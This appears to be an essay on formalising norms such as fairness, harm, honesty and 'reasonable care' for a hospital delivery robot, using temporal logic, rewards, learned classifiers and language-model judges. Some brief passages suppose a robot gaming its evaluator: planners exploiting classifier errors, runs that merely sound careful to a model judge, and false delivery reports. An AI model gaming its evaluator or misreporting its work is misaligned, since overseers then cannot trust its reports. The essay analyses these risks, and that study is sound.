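For all runs with a request from ward A and for all runs with a request from ward B, the deliveries must happen at the same step. This is too strict for a real building, because one slow lift on one shift breaks it. Replacing the second "for all" with "there exists" makes it too weak. If ward A usually waits 10 minutes and occasionally 25, while ward B usually waits 25 and occasionally 10, every A run has a B run with the same wait, and vice versa. The norm is then met even though ward B usually waits longer.

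The missing ingredient is probability, which HyperPCTL supplies. It can compare the probabilities of events from different starting states:

$$\forall s\,\forall s'.\;(\mathit{askA}_{s} \wedge \mathit{askB}_{s'}) \rightarrow \mathbb{P}(\mathsf{F}_{\le 10}\,\mathit{done}_{s}) = \mathbb{P}(\mathsf{F}_{\le 10}\,\mathit{done}_{s'})$$

The norm that both wards must have the same chance of a delivery within ten minutes compares two probabilities. HyperPCTL can express such comparisons, but *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking HyperPCTL formulas on MDPs is undecidable in general. The paper therefore studies a fragment that only compares probabilities, or weighted sums of them, and many formulas in this fragment can be checked in polynomial time.

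The method turns the comparison into a reward. The designer gives 1 for a quick delivery to A and −1 for a quick delivery to B, then finds the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can achieve. If the range includes zero, some mixture of the two extreme policies treats the wards equally. For example, if one policy gives A an advantage of 0.3 and another gives B an advantage of 0.1, a robot that follows the first policy a quarter of the time and the second the rest of the time has no bias overall.

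Gerlach and colleagues also checked a trick of John von Neumann's that a robot could use to choose fairly between two wards with a biased source of random bits. It draws two bits, takes the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If every bit has the same bias, the two outcomes are equally likely. The researchers let the probability of a 0 vary from bit to bit between 0.59 and 0.61. Exact equality then failed, but the two outcomes' probabilities always stayed within 0.1 of each other. (The worst gap works out at about 0.04.)

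A reward can measure unfairness between runs, but maximising it does not produce fairness, because the highest value favours ward A and the lowest favours ward B, while the hospital wants a value near zero. An objective that applies a function to the expected return, such as minus its absolute value, captures the norm, and so do Miura's thresholds on several expected returns. A robot that never leaves its charger also treats the wards equally, so the hospital must either add a minimum level of service or instead maximise service to the worse-served ward. Some hyperproperties need more than expected returns because they compare two runs moment by moment. Gerlach and colleagues explain that to check these, a program must generally model two copies of the system side by side.

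Restricting a robot's behaviour never breaks a norm like $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{isolation}$, but Clarkson and Schneider point out that it can break a hyperproperty. If the robot picks at random which ward to serve first and an engineer later makes it settle ties alphabetically, every remaining run was possible before, but ward B now always comes second. A supervisor that removes forbidden actions one at a time could break a hyperproperty in the same way.

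### Keeping a secret

Confidentiality norms compare runs too. Suppose visitors must not be able to tell from the robot's movements that it is carrying HIV medicine. Following a security policy that Clarkson and colleagues formalise, the hospital could require

$$\forall \xi\,\exists \xi'.\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hiv}_{\xi'} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{seen}_{\xi} \leftrightarrow \mathit{seen}_{\xi'})$$

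where $\mathit{seen}$ stands for whatever a visitor can observe. Every run must have a possible counterpart that looks the same from the corridor and involves no HIV medicine. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) applies a similar idea to routes. It assumes an intruder who knows how the robot moves and what its task is, but not its exact control strategy. The planner computes a route into a secret region together with an alternative route that leads somewhere innocent.

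An innocent explanation can be possible but unlikely. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that only considers which outputs are possible. But if it picks each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three. A hospital that cares about what visitors will probably guess therefore needs a formula with probabilities here too.

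### Learning from formulas about several runs

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on HyperLTL formulas. It replaces each "there exists a run" with a function of the runs quantified before it. It then lines up the runs step by step, computes the formula's robustness on the combined run, and uses that robustness as the reward for a standard learning algorithm.

In one test, a firefighter had to put out fires while a medic rescued victims, stayed close to the firefighter and kept out of burning cells. On a 3×3 grid, the medic needed about 144 steps with the formula's reward and 787 with a hand-written one. Results were mixed in another test, where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Agents trained with the formula took about 8 to 23 steps across the four maps. But on two maps they collided more often than agents with no safety method (0.25 against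 0.19 collisions on one, 0.53 against 0.28 on the other), though the differences are within the reported error. A "shield" that blocks unsafe actions prevented every collision, but agents using it usually took more steps.

Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *HyPOLE* to agents that see only part of their surroundings and must act without seeing one another's runs. They report clear advantages over standard methods in simulated battles and a wildfire task. In a small worked example of what their formulas measure, a firefighting drone and a medical drone each have two sample runs. One of the medical runs stays within range of both firefighting runs, so "for every firefighting run there is a suitable medical run" holds with probability 1. But only three of the four possible pairs stay in range, so if the drones chose their runs independently and at random, they would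 lose contact a quarter of the time.

In both papers, each run in the formula belongs to a different agent with its own policy, and the tests concern coordination. The ward norm instead compares two runs of the same robot. A designer could adapt the method by simulating shifts for ward A and ward B side by side under one policy and rewarding matching deliveries. The simulation would have to keep each copy of the robot from seeing the other, because the robot won't have a second copy to observe on a real shift.

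### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some norms require comparing the actual run with one that never took place. Jonathan Richens and colleagues give a medical example in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). Half of all patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so its survival rate is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, because it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have died without it. But if the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of those who die under treatment 2 would have lived without it, so treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

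Any score based only on outcomes ranks the treatments equally. A designer could add a bonus for choosing treatment 1, but the bonus would depend on how these particular drugs work. If the two drugs swapped mechanisms, the survival statistics would stay the same, but the bonus would favour the harmful drug. For roughly this reason, Richens and colleagues can prove that an agent that maximises any objective based on factual outcomes will, after some change in the environment, do harm that it could have avoided without losing utility. They propose subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm, computed from a causal model.

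*What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL* (Ashton, 2020) describes the kind of model needed to find out what would have happened under a different action. This is a structural causal model, which has noise variables for everything left to chance and equations that determine every other variable from its causes and the noise. One keeps the noise fixed, changes the action and solves the equations again.

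A serious objection is that data may not determine whether a treatment harms anyone. Treatment 2 harms nobody if the patients allergic to it would all have died of the disease, but it harms 20% of patients if they would all have recovered untreated. In either case 80% of treated and 50% of untreated patients survive, so a trial comparing the two groups could not distinguish the cases. Counterfactual harm is therefore harder to capture than fairness between wards, because even the complete distribution of runs under every policy does not determine it. A simulator can always produce an answer by replaying a run with the same random numbers, but two simulators with identical transition probabilities can give different answers because they may assign the random numbers to events differently.

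The amount of harm also depends on the comparison. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms none when each is compared with no treatment. When the two are compared with each other, each harms 16%, if patients' responses to them are independent. Considering only what would have happened otherwise gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have had the same effect. If the robot blocks the fire exit a minute before a porter would have blocked it anyway, a simple comparison finds no harm, even though the robot blocked it. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of harm in 2022 that uses a more elaborate account of causation to deal with such cases.

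Avoiding harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose 85% of patients survived under treatment 2, 15% died and 7.5% were harmed. An agent that counted each harmed patient as one extra death would score treatment 2 at −22.5 per hundred patients and treatment 1 at −20. It would choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die. Someone who cares only about survival will see this as a reason to ignore counterfactuals. But medicine and law distinguish between killing a patient and failing to save one, so a designer who wants to encode medical or legal norms needs a way to represent that distinction.

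### What the robot caused, knew and intended

Ashton notes that the law usually prohibits causing a death, not the death itself. Britain's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms to create or contribute to disorderly markets, although markets can become disorderly without them. Logics of agency capture part of the distinction between causing an outcome and the outcome merely occurring. The "sees to it that" operator used by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas requires an agent's action to guarantee the outcome, and a common variant also requires that the outcome was not already inevitable. A robot that parks across the fire exit sees to it that the exit is blocked, but a robot standing nearby when the ceiling falls in does not. Requiring a guarantee is too strict for most law, because a robot that shoves a trolley towards the exit with a 90% chance of jamming it would not count as seeing to it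 that the exit is blocked.

Norms against lying depend on knowledge. Epistemic logic adds an operator $\mathsf{K}$, where $\mathsf{K}\varphi$ is true at a moment if $\varphi$ is true at that moment on every possible run that would have given the robot the same observations so far. A rule against reporting deliveries that the robot knows it has not made is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{report} \wedge \mathsf{K}\,\neg\mathit{delivered})$$

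Suppose the robot's tray sensor reads "full", the medicine is still on the tray, and the robot reports a delivery. If the sensor is always right, the robot knows that the report is false. If the sensor sometimes sticks at "full" after a delivery, the same reading could have occurred on a run where the report was true, so the robot does not know that the report is false. The actual run is the same in both cases, so knowledge in this sense depends on comparing that run with other possible runs. Clarkson and colleagues say that their more general logic, HyperCTL*, includes epistemic temporal logic as a special case.

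This definition depends on the information available to the robot, not on how the robot uses it. A robot whose policy ignores the tray sensor still "knows" that the tray is full. Under this definition, the robot also knows everything that follows from its observations, however hard it would be to work out. Whether a false report was a lie also depends on whether the robot was trying to deceive anyone.

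Intention is the hardest of these to establish from outside. Ashton's example is spoofing, which American law defines as placing market orders with the intent to cancel them. One trader might place an order and cancel it because the price has moved. Another might place and cancel the same order at the same times, having planned to cancel from the start. The market record would be the same in both cases. A long series of cancelled orders would be evidence of a plan, but a single one doesn't show whether the trader intended to cancel when placing the order.

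An investigator who has the agent's policy can learn more than one who only watches the agent, because they can test the policy in other situations. For example, they can check whether the agent would have cancelled if the price had not moved. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 theory of intention suggests a similar test. It treats an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. If the robot wakes a patient while passing at night, the investigator can check whether it would have made more noise had the patient stayed asleep. A robot that woke the patient as a side effect would have kept driving without making more noise.

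Ashton suggests looking inside the agent as well. He counts an outcome as directly intended if the agent's action causes it and the agent desires it, and he thinks a learned value function allows inferences about what the agent desires. But the state in which the patient is awake may have a high value only because the robot is now close to its delivery. A policy can also fit more than one goal. If a bell rings at every delivery and only then, a robot rewarded for deliveries and one rewarded for ringing the bell behave identically throughout the building. Another problem is that some agents learn which actions earn reward without predicting their results and so, as Ashton says, do not explicitly expect any outcome.

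He lists temporal logics that can express sequences, probabilities and causes, but in 2020 he knew of no comparable extension for intention. A regulator can ban conduct that usually accompanies the intention, for example by forbidding traders to cancel an order within five seconds. LTL can express that rule easily, and anyone can check compliance from the record. But the rule also applies to traders who honestly change their minds within five seconds, and it doesn't apply to spoofers who wait longer before cancelling.

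## Standards such as "reasonable care"

A five-second limit on cancelling orders replaces a question about intention with one that a clock can answer, and it misjudges some traders. The hospital's last norm, "drive with reasonable care", invites a similar replacement. In LTL the norm itself is short:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{care}$$

A reward function for this standard is as short as the formula. It gives −1 at every step where "care" is false, and 0 otherwise. The formula needs no counters or probabilities, and the reward is Markov if the state contains whatever "care" depends on. All the difficulty is in writing the labelling function that marks the atomic proposition "care" true or false in each state, and neither temporal logic nor the theory of rewards helps with that.

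So a norm can be hard to encode for two unrelated reasons. The language's operators may be too weak, as LTL's were for inspections on even-numbered shifts, or the basic terms may have no settled meaning, which stronger operators would not fix.

### Vehicles in the park

"Near the patient" is vague. When the robot is a metre and a half away, people who know all the facts may still be unsure whether it is near. A cut-off at one metre removes the doubt, though the exact figure is arbitrary.

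Open texture is harder to remove. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 with the example of a cat that suddenly grows to a gigantic size. The word "cat" had caused no trouble before, but no earlier definition settles whether it still applies. Adding more cut-offs to a definition doesn't prevent such cases, because a new case can be strange in a respect the definition doesn't mention.

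H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with the example of a working military truck that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Doubt can arise even where the word clearly applies, because people also read a rule in light of its purpose. Similarly, if a hospital bans vehicles from a ward and defines them as anything with wheels and a motor, the ban includes powered wheelchairs.

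### When a norm gets its content

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. His later article, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates this timing from how detailed a law is. A single speed limit for the whole hospital is a simple rule, and a table of limits for every corridor and hour is a complex one. People often complain that rules cover too much or too little, but a more detailed rule can remove many of those errors without becoming a standard.

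A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. Suppose experts need 300 hours to write a rule for how a robot should pass a blind corner, while settling one disputed pass under a standard takes 10 hours. The rule saves time once there are more than 30 disputes. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often in much the same form, as most of a delivery robot's conduct does.

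A robot also needs its label before it acts. A designer who writes a definition of "care", or trains a reward on examples of it, supplies the standard's content in advance. This turns the standard into a rule for the robot, although a court can still supply different content later. Using Learned Hand's formula for negligence doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to decide which precautions to compare and what an injury costs.

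### Traffic law as a test case

Traffic law uses vague standards even though drivers need clear rules to coordinate with strangers at speed. The Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. The more detailed Dutch regulations require drivers to keep right "as much as possible" and to stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to reasonably do so.

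The general prohibition covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous. Software can handle listed exceptions by turning the priorities between rules into explicit conditions, for example if traffic jams and police instructions are the only exceptions to keeping right. But the general prohibition adds "unless this would cause danger" to every rule, and a formula can express that only by using "danger" as another atomic proposition.

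A car often needn't know exactly where the boundary lies if it always keeps well inside it, but this fails when keeping well inside one standard risks violating another. Google capped its self-driving cars at 25 miles per hour on roads with a limit of 35, for safety. California police then stopped one that was doing 24 with a queue behind it, because state law forbids driving slowly enough to block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic. The hospital's robot faces the same problem if it crawls down a corridor in front of an emergency team.

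Researchers who write traffic rules in temporal logic know that the law is imprecise. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) says that formal methods address the ambiguity of rules in natural language. Formal methods do remove the ambiguity from the car's instructions, but only because somebody has chosen one reading of the rule, and the formula can't show that this reading was correct.

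*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues in Munich, describes the group's choices in enough detail for others to check them. The group starts from German statutes, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restate each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can review it, then define predicates and combine them into a formula in metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to LTL's operators. Three of their rules show what they had to decide in order to write the formulas.

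### Keeping a safe distance

German law requires enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. For a car $k$ that follows a car $p$, at speeds $v_k$ and $v_p$, Maierhofer and colleagues define the safe distance as

$$\frac{v_k^2}{2|a_k|} - \frac{v_p^2}{2|a_p|} + v_k t_d$$

where $a_k$ and $a_p$ are the strongest braking each car can manage and $t_d$ is the follower's reaction time. They set the braking limits at 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is about 11 metres.

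At that speed, Germany's schedule of fines penalises drivers who follow the car ahead at less than about 27 metres. So a car that keeps a gap of 12 metres satisfies the formula but could still incur a fine. The short reaction time makes sense for a computer, and perhaps the law should allow automated cars to follow more closely. But that is a policy decision, and here it is made by setting an engineering parameter.

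The braking figures matter as much. If the follower can brake at only 7 metres per second squared, for example because of worn tyres, the same formula requires about 30 metres. The researchers intend the rule to account for the weather too, so someone has to adjust the figures to the road and the car.

When another car cuts in, the formula suspends the rule with respect to that car for three seconds so that the driver behind can drop back. A driver who instead speeds up to within a metre of the other car during those seconds still complies with this rule.

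### Braking without good reason

The driver in front may not brake hard without a compelling reason. The formula treats braking as unnecessary in two situations:

- There is no vehicle ahead in the lane, and the car slows by more than 2 metres per second squared.
- There is a vehicle ahead at a safe distance, and the car's acceleration is more than 2 metres per second squared below that vehicle's.

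Under the formula, only vehicles count as reasons for braking. A driver who brakes hard for a deer, a child or a fallen ladder on an otherwise clear road violates it. So does a driver who slows gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, while the car in front accelerates at 1. The legal rule protects the people behind, but the formula includes no condition about them. It therefore prohibits hard braking on an empty road at night but allows a driver to brake repeatedly at 1.9 metres per second squared to frighten a tailgater.

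The printed definition also mistakenly has "if the car is slowing down, then" instead of "the car is slowing down, and", so a car that isn't braking at all counts as braking unnecessarily. The evaluation must have used the intended version, since 95% of drivers passed. A careful reader can correct this mistake from the text alone, but to correct the case of the deer, someone has to decide what counts as a good reason for braking. Adding "animal" to the list would cover the deer but not other unlisted objects.

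### Impeding the flow of traffic

Drivers may not hold up traffic by driving slowly without good reason. The formula for this rule requires a car with no slow vehicle ahead to drive no more than 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) below its maximum permitted speed. Where there is no limit, the formula uses a recommended speed of about 132 kilometres per hour, so the car must drive at about 78 or faster.

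A driver doing 80 kilometres per hour in the left lane complies even with twenty cars stuck behind. A driver heading for the next exit at 70 with a damaged tyre violates the rule, even if the road is otherwise empty. For lorries, the maximum in the evaluation is 80 kilometres per hour, which puts the minimum at 26, so a lorry driving at 30 on a clear motorway counts as preserving the flow of traffic.

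Huang and colleagues cite this norm as one that needs context and that true-or-false compliance can't adequately capture. They are right about the context, but a graded score doesn't provide it. The robustness of "at least 78 kilometres per hour" is the distance from that speed, which is the same whether twenty cars are waiting behind or none. They also simplified the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left by omitting its exceptions for access ramps and broad lane markings, because their recordings contained neither. This was harmless for those recordings, but the exceptions would matter on a road with ramps.

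### Junctions

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work to junctions, where they had to define even more judgement-laden terms.

| Term | Definition in the evaluation | A case it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for 3 seconds, less than a metre from the line | A driver makes a full stop of two seconds, looks both ways and drives on |
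| Being able to stop at a yellow light | Coming to rest before the junction at no more than 4 metres per second squared | A driver continues because ice makes that braking impossible |
| Causing another car to brake | The other car is at most 15 metres behind and slows by at least 1 metre per second squared | The other driver slows down to look for a parking space |

The last definition checks for a certain distance and braking at the same time, rather than for a cause. It is part of the definition of "endangering" another car, which also includes minimum time gaps of 1 second and half a second between the two cars' use of the same patch of road.

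The rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the driver must obey, and obeying violates the traffic-light formula. The researchers state that they don't cover these situations, so the omissions are not mistakes about the meaning of the law. But a car that used the formulas in a real city would need some way to recognise when it had left the situations they cover.

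### What recorded traffic can test

The motorway evaluation used more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule evaluated. At the recorded junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, and most of the others rolled slowly through or stopped on or just after the line.

These percentages measure how often the formulas were true, not whether the formulas were right. A low figure could mean that drivers break the law or that the definition is too strict. Drivers are probably at fault for rolling stops, but the braking rule's 5% could include people who had good reasons. To distinguish the two explanations, lawyers would have to judge individual recordings without seeing the formula's result. The junction study partly addresses this with hand-made test scenes, but its designers wrote both the scenes and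 the rules, so the scenes contain the difficulties they had already thought of.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to decide cases with poor evidence, whereas an automated car records the scene. That is a reason to expect precise rules to work better for machines than for people. Better records settle disputes about speed and distance, but two judges could watch a perfect recording and still disagree about whether a pigeon is a good reason to brake hard.

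A designer might still prefer to have the formulas, and there is a good case for that. Everyone can read the lorry's minimum speed and object to it. A legislature could also adopt the thresholds, which would make them the law rather than a guess about it.

### Learning from judged examples

A hand-written reward inherits every one of these choices. Subtracting 1 for braking harder than 2 metres per second squared penalises the driver who brakes for a deer. A learned reward seems more promising because nobody has to define the term. One common method shows people pairs of runs, asks which is better, and fits a score $r$ so that the probability of preferring run $x$ to run $y$ is

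$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

If nurses compared pairs of videos of the hospital robot, the score could reflect combinations of speed, noise and distance that no one had managed to describe.

The score also hides their disagreements. Suppose 70% of nurses prefer a slow pass to a quick one. The fitted difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, whether every nurse leans slightly towards the slow pass or a firm majority opposes a firm minority. In the second case the number reflects how many nurses hold each view, and a hospital would be wrong to read it as a degree of carefulness.

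New cases are also a problem. If every video showed adults, the score for a crawling toddler depends on which adults the toddler resembles in the model. Nobody chose that score, and nothing marks it as a guess. A written definition can be just as wrong about toddlers, but a reader can see that it doesn't mention them.

Court decisions would be more authoritative than nurses' opinions, but there are too few of them. Dutch law makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for injuring a cyclist or pedestrian unless the accident was beyond the driver's control, which courts seldom accept. The decisions depend on local detail. For example, one court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual at night in a city like Amsterdam. A model would need many consistent decisions about a stable set of factors, but these decisions are few and vary a good deal. Recordings of ordinary drivers are plentiful,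 but a model would learn from them what drivers do, including rolling stops.

Optimisation makes the remaining errors worse. Suppose a learned score wrongly approves 1% of careless routes, and the robot's planner considers 1,000 careless routes that are faster than any careful one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the score approves at least one careless route is $1-0.99^{1000}$, which is above 99.99%. The planner will then choose a careless route because it is faster. An error rate measured on ordinary routes is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the routes the robot chooses. A planner that searches for runs satisfying a formula has the same problem if the formula contains a learned term.

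### Learned terms inside a formula

Formulas can contain learned terms because an atomic proposition can be the output of a classifier. The hospital could write

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{hardBrake} \rightarrow \mathit{goodReason})$$

with a measured threshold for hard braking and a classifier, trained on judged examples, for good reasons. The formula would still handle exceptions and timing explicitly, and the classifier would do only what nobody can define.

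Some work on learned predicates still uses a hand-written definition to decide whether a predicate holds. In the forecast-based robustness of Lin and colleagues, learning only estimates how firmly it holds. If the sign of the learned value conflicts with the definition, their method sets the value to zero. This keeps the score consistent with the definition, as they intended, but it also means that the verdict overlooks deer if the definition does.

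Temporal formulas are also sensitive to a classifier's mistakes. Over a shift of 5,000 steps, independent false alarms on 0.1% of steps make $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{care}$ false on about 99% of perfectly careful shifts, just as small chances of entry added up under the isolation norm. With an undiscounted reward of −1 per alarm, these false alarms lower the total by about 5 points on average, which hardly changes the ranking of policies if all have the same false-alarm rate. A designer who uses LTL could require several alarms in a row before counting a violation, but that would miss brief lapses.

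This gives summed rewards an advantage over "always" in handling noise, but not in expressing what the standard means. The advantage disappears when the classifier's errors depend on the robot's behaviour. If the classifier tends to mistake reversing for carelessness, the robot learns not to reverse.

### Language models as judges

A language model can take the classifier's place. The designer gives it a description of the run and a written standard, and asks whether the robot took reasonable care. The model can consider circumstances that nobody listed, such as a dog in the corridor, without new training examples.

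Researchers usually test a language model's judgments by checking how often they match people's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, but its verdict sometimes depended on which answer came first. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether one act met a legal standard.

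Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most cases are easy. If people call 95% of the robot's passes careful, a model that always answers "careful" agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For a model that always answers "careful", the observed agreement with people and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. A hospital should therefore test a model judge on doubtful cases, where people also disagree.

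Legal tests show another difficulty with agreement. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent influenced the model, and prompting it to decide more like a human judge did not work. This is a failure if the model is meant to predict these judges, but some people would say that it applied the law better than they did.

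Jonathan Choi, a law professor, reported the same year that models' interpretations of legal language depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so their agreement rates are a poor guide to current models. Better models may well give more consistent answers, but they can't remove disagreement among the people whose judgement they are supposed to match.

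In Kaplow's terms, a model used as a judge is part standard and part rule. Like a court, it can look at the particular case after the event. But its training and prompt have already fixed how it will respond, so it resembles a very detailed rule that nobody has written out or read. If the robot trains against its verdicts, the robot may learn to produce runs that sound careful when described, even if they are not.

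Choosing between temporal logic and reward functions settles very little about what "reasonable care" means, because open texture is a problem for both. A formula can use any label that a reward can use, whether the label comes from a threshold, a classifier, a language model or a nurse watching a screen. Random errors in the label do less harm in a reward than in a formula, and written definitions are easier to criticise, but a designer can attach a written definition to a reward or put a learned term in a formula.

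The more useful choice is how the standard's meaning can change after the robot starts work. Lin, Xing and colleagues treat the formalised rules as fixed during deployment, which gives the planner a stable target. The hospital could keep the rules fixed within a shift and still have staff review doubtful passes every month. Their rulings would then revise the definition or become new training examples. The hospital should know who gave the provisional answer that the robot must act on until the review.

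## Whether some norms resist every encoding

Each monthly review of doubtful passes will add something to the hospital's definition of "care". The philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy have each argued that additions like these never produce a complete rule for moral judgement. Their arguments are the strongest case that nobody can codify certain norms, that is, write them as rules that give the right answer when combined with the facts.

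### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979) begins *Virtue and Reason* with kindness, which he counts as a kind of knowledge because a kind person reliably notices what a situation requires. He argues that no set of rules captures this knowledge.

1. A kind person reliably judges what to do, including in new situations.
2. This takes more than attention to feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but what matters is that another person has a right to it, and a kind person can tell when that is so.
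3. Nobody can rank such concerns in advance for every situation that life may bring.
4. However carefully she writes a code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong, although she has not changed her mind.
5. So no code captures what she knows.

In McDowell's example, a woman misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. The rule "comfort a friend in trouble rather than go to a party" fits this case, but it gives the wrong answer if the party is a farewell for her own brother and the friend's trouble can wait until morning. An exception for farewells would fix that, but it would give the wrong answer if the friend has just been bereaved. An exception for parties that "matter more" would cover both cases, but applying it requires the same judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

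The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which McDowell supports mainly by appealing to the reader's experience. His longest argument instead opposes the belief that people who cannot state a rule cannot be applying a concept consistently. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Any finite series of correct answers is compatible with his going on like this. McDowell thinks our confidence that people won't do so rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, the lack of a formula for kindness is no reason to doubt that kind people judge consistently.

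This is a good answer to someone who thinks that reason always needs a formula. But it doesn't support the fourth premise, because a one-line program can add 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) also points out that if the argument from Wittgenstein showed that rules fall short, it would show this for every concept, so morality would no longer be special.

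### A reason that changes sides

Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. He sets it out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*.

1. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case can be no reason in another, or a reason against. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons.
2. A moral principle gives a feature the same role in every case. An absolute principle makes every act with the feature wrong. A contributory principle makes every such act worse in one respect, even if other features outweigh it.
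3. So sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles.

Dancy's main example concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. You then have no reason left to believe that it is red, so the old reason has not merely been outweighed. Dancy thinks that reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour when the point is to protest against the law.

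In the hospital, a robot that moves silently could be welcome among sleeping patients but a hazard to a blind patient who relies on hearing it.

| | Sleeping patient | Blind patient walking |
|---|---|---|
| Silent robot | good | bad |
| Audible robot | bad | good |

A score that adds one fixed amount for silence and another for the blind patient's presence cannot rank both good cases above both bad ones, for the same arithmetic reason as in the corridor rule.

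However, a Markov reward need not add a fixed amount for each feature, so the designer can give 1 in the good cases and −1 in the bad ones. LTL can also express the rule, as $\mathsf{G}\,((\mathit{sleeping} \rightarrow \mathit{silent}) \wedge (\mathit{blind} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{silent}))$. Holism therefore rules out a list of features with fixed weights, which is much weaker than ruling out codification. It does show how the additions begin, because when a blind patient walks past sleeping ones, the robot cannot satisfy this formula and someone has to write another clause.

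### Principles that allow for exceptions

As generalists, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think morality rests on principles. They reply to Dancy that the same consideration may count for some acts and against others in a regular pattern. Suppose goodness is the same thing as pleasure without malice. Pleasure then counts in favour of some acts and not others, as holism requires, but one principle covers all of them. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would hold only by a "cosmic accident". In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wider debate, McKeever and Ridge reply that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is, which holism leaves open.

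John Horty shows how such principles could work in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). A default is a rule that supports a conclusion unless something sets it aside, much like the defeasible rules of deontic logic. For Horty, a reason is the condition of a default that currently applies. The drug example then needs three defaults:

- If a thing looks red, conclude that it is red.
- If you have taken the drug, set the previous default aside.
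- If a thing looks red and you have taken the drug, conclude that it is blue.

Looking red is a reason to believe "red" without the drug, but it is no reason at all with the drug, because the first default no longer applies. The reason changes even though the three defaults stay the same. Horty also lets further defaults set the priorities between defaults, so which default takes precedence can depend on the case.

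This shows that holism does not imply that there are no principles. The list of defaults may still never end, because somebody had to know about the drug to write the second one. Richard Holton proposes leaving the list open. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Every verdict then follows from some principle, but there need not be a finite set of principles that yields every verdict. A program could not check "that's it" without a complete list of the principles.

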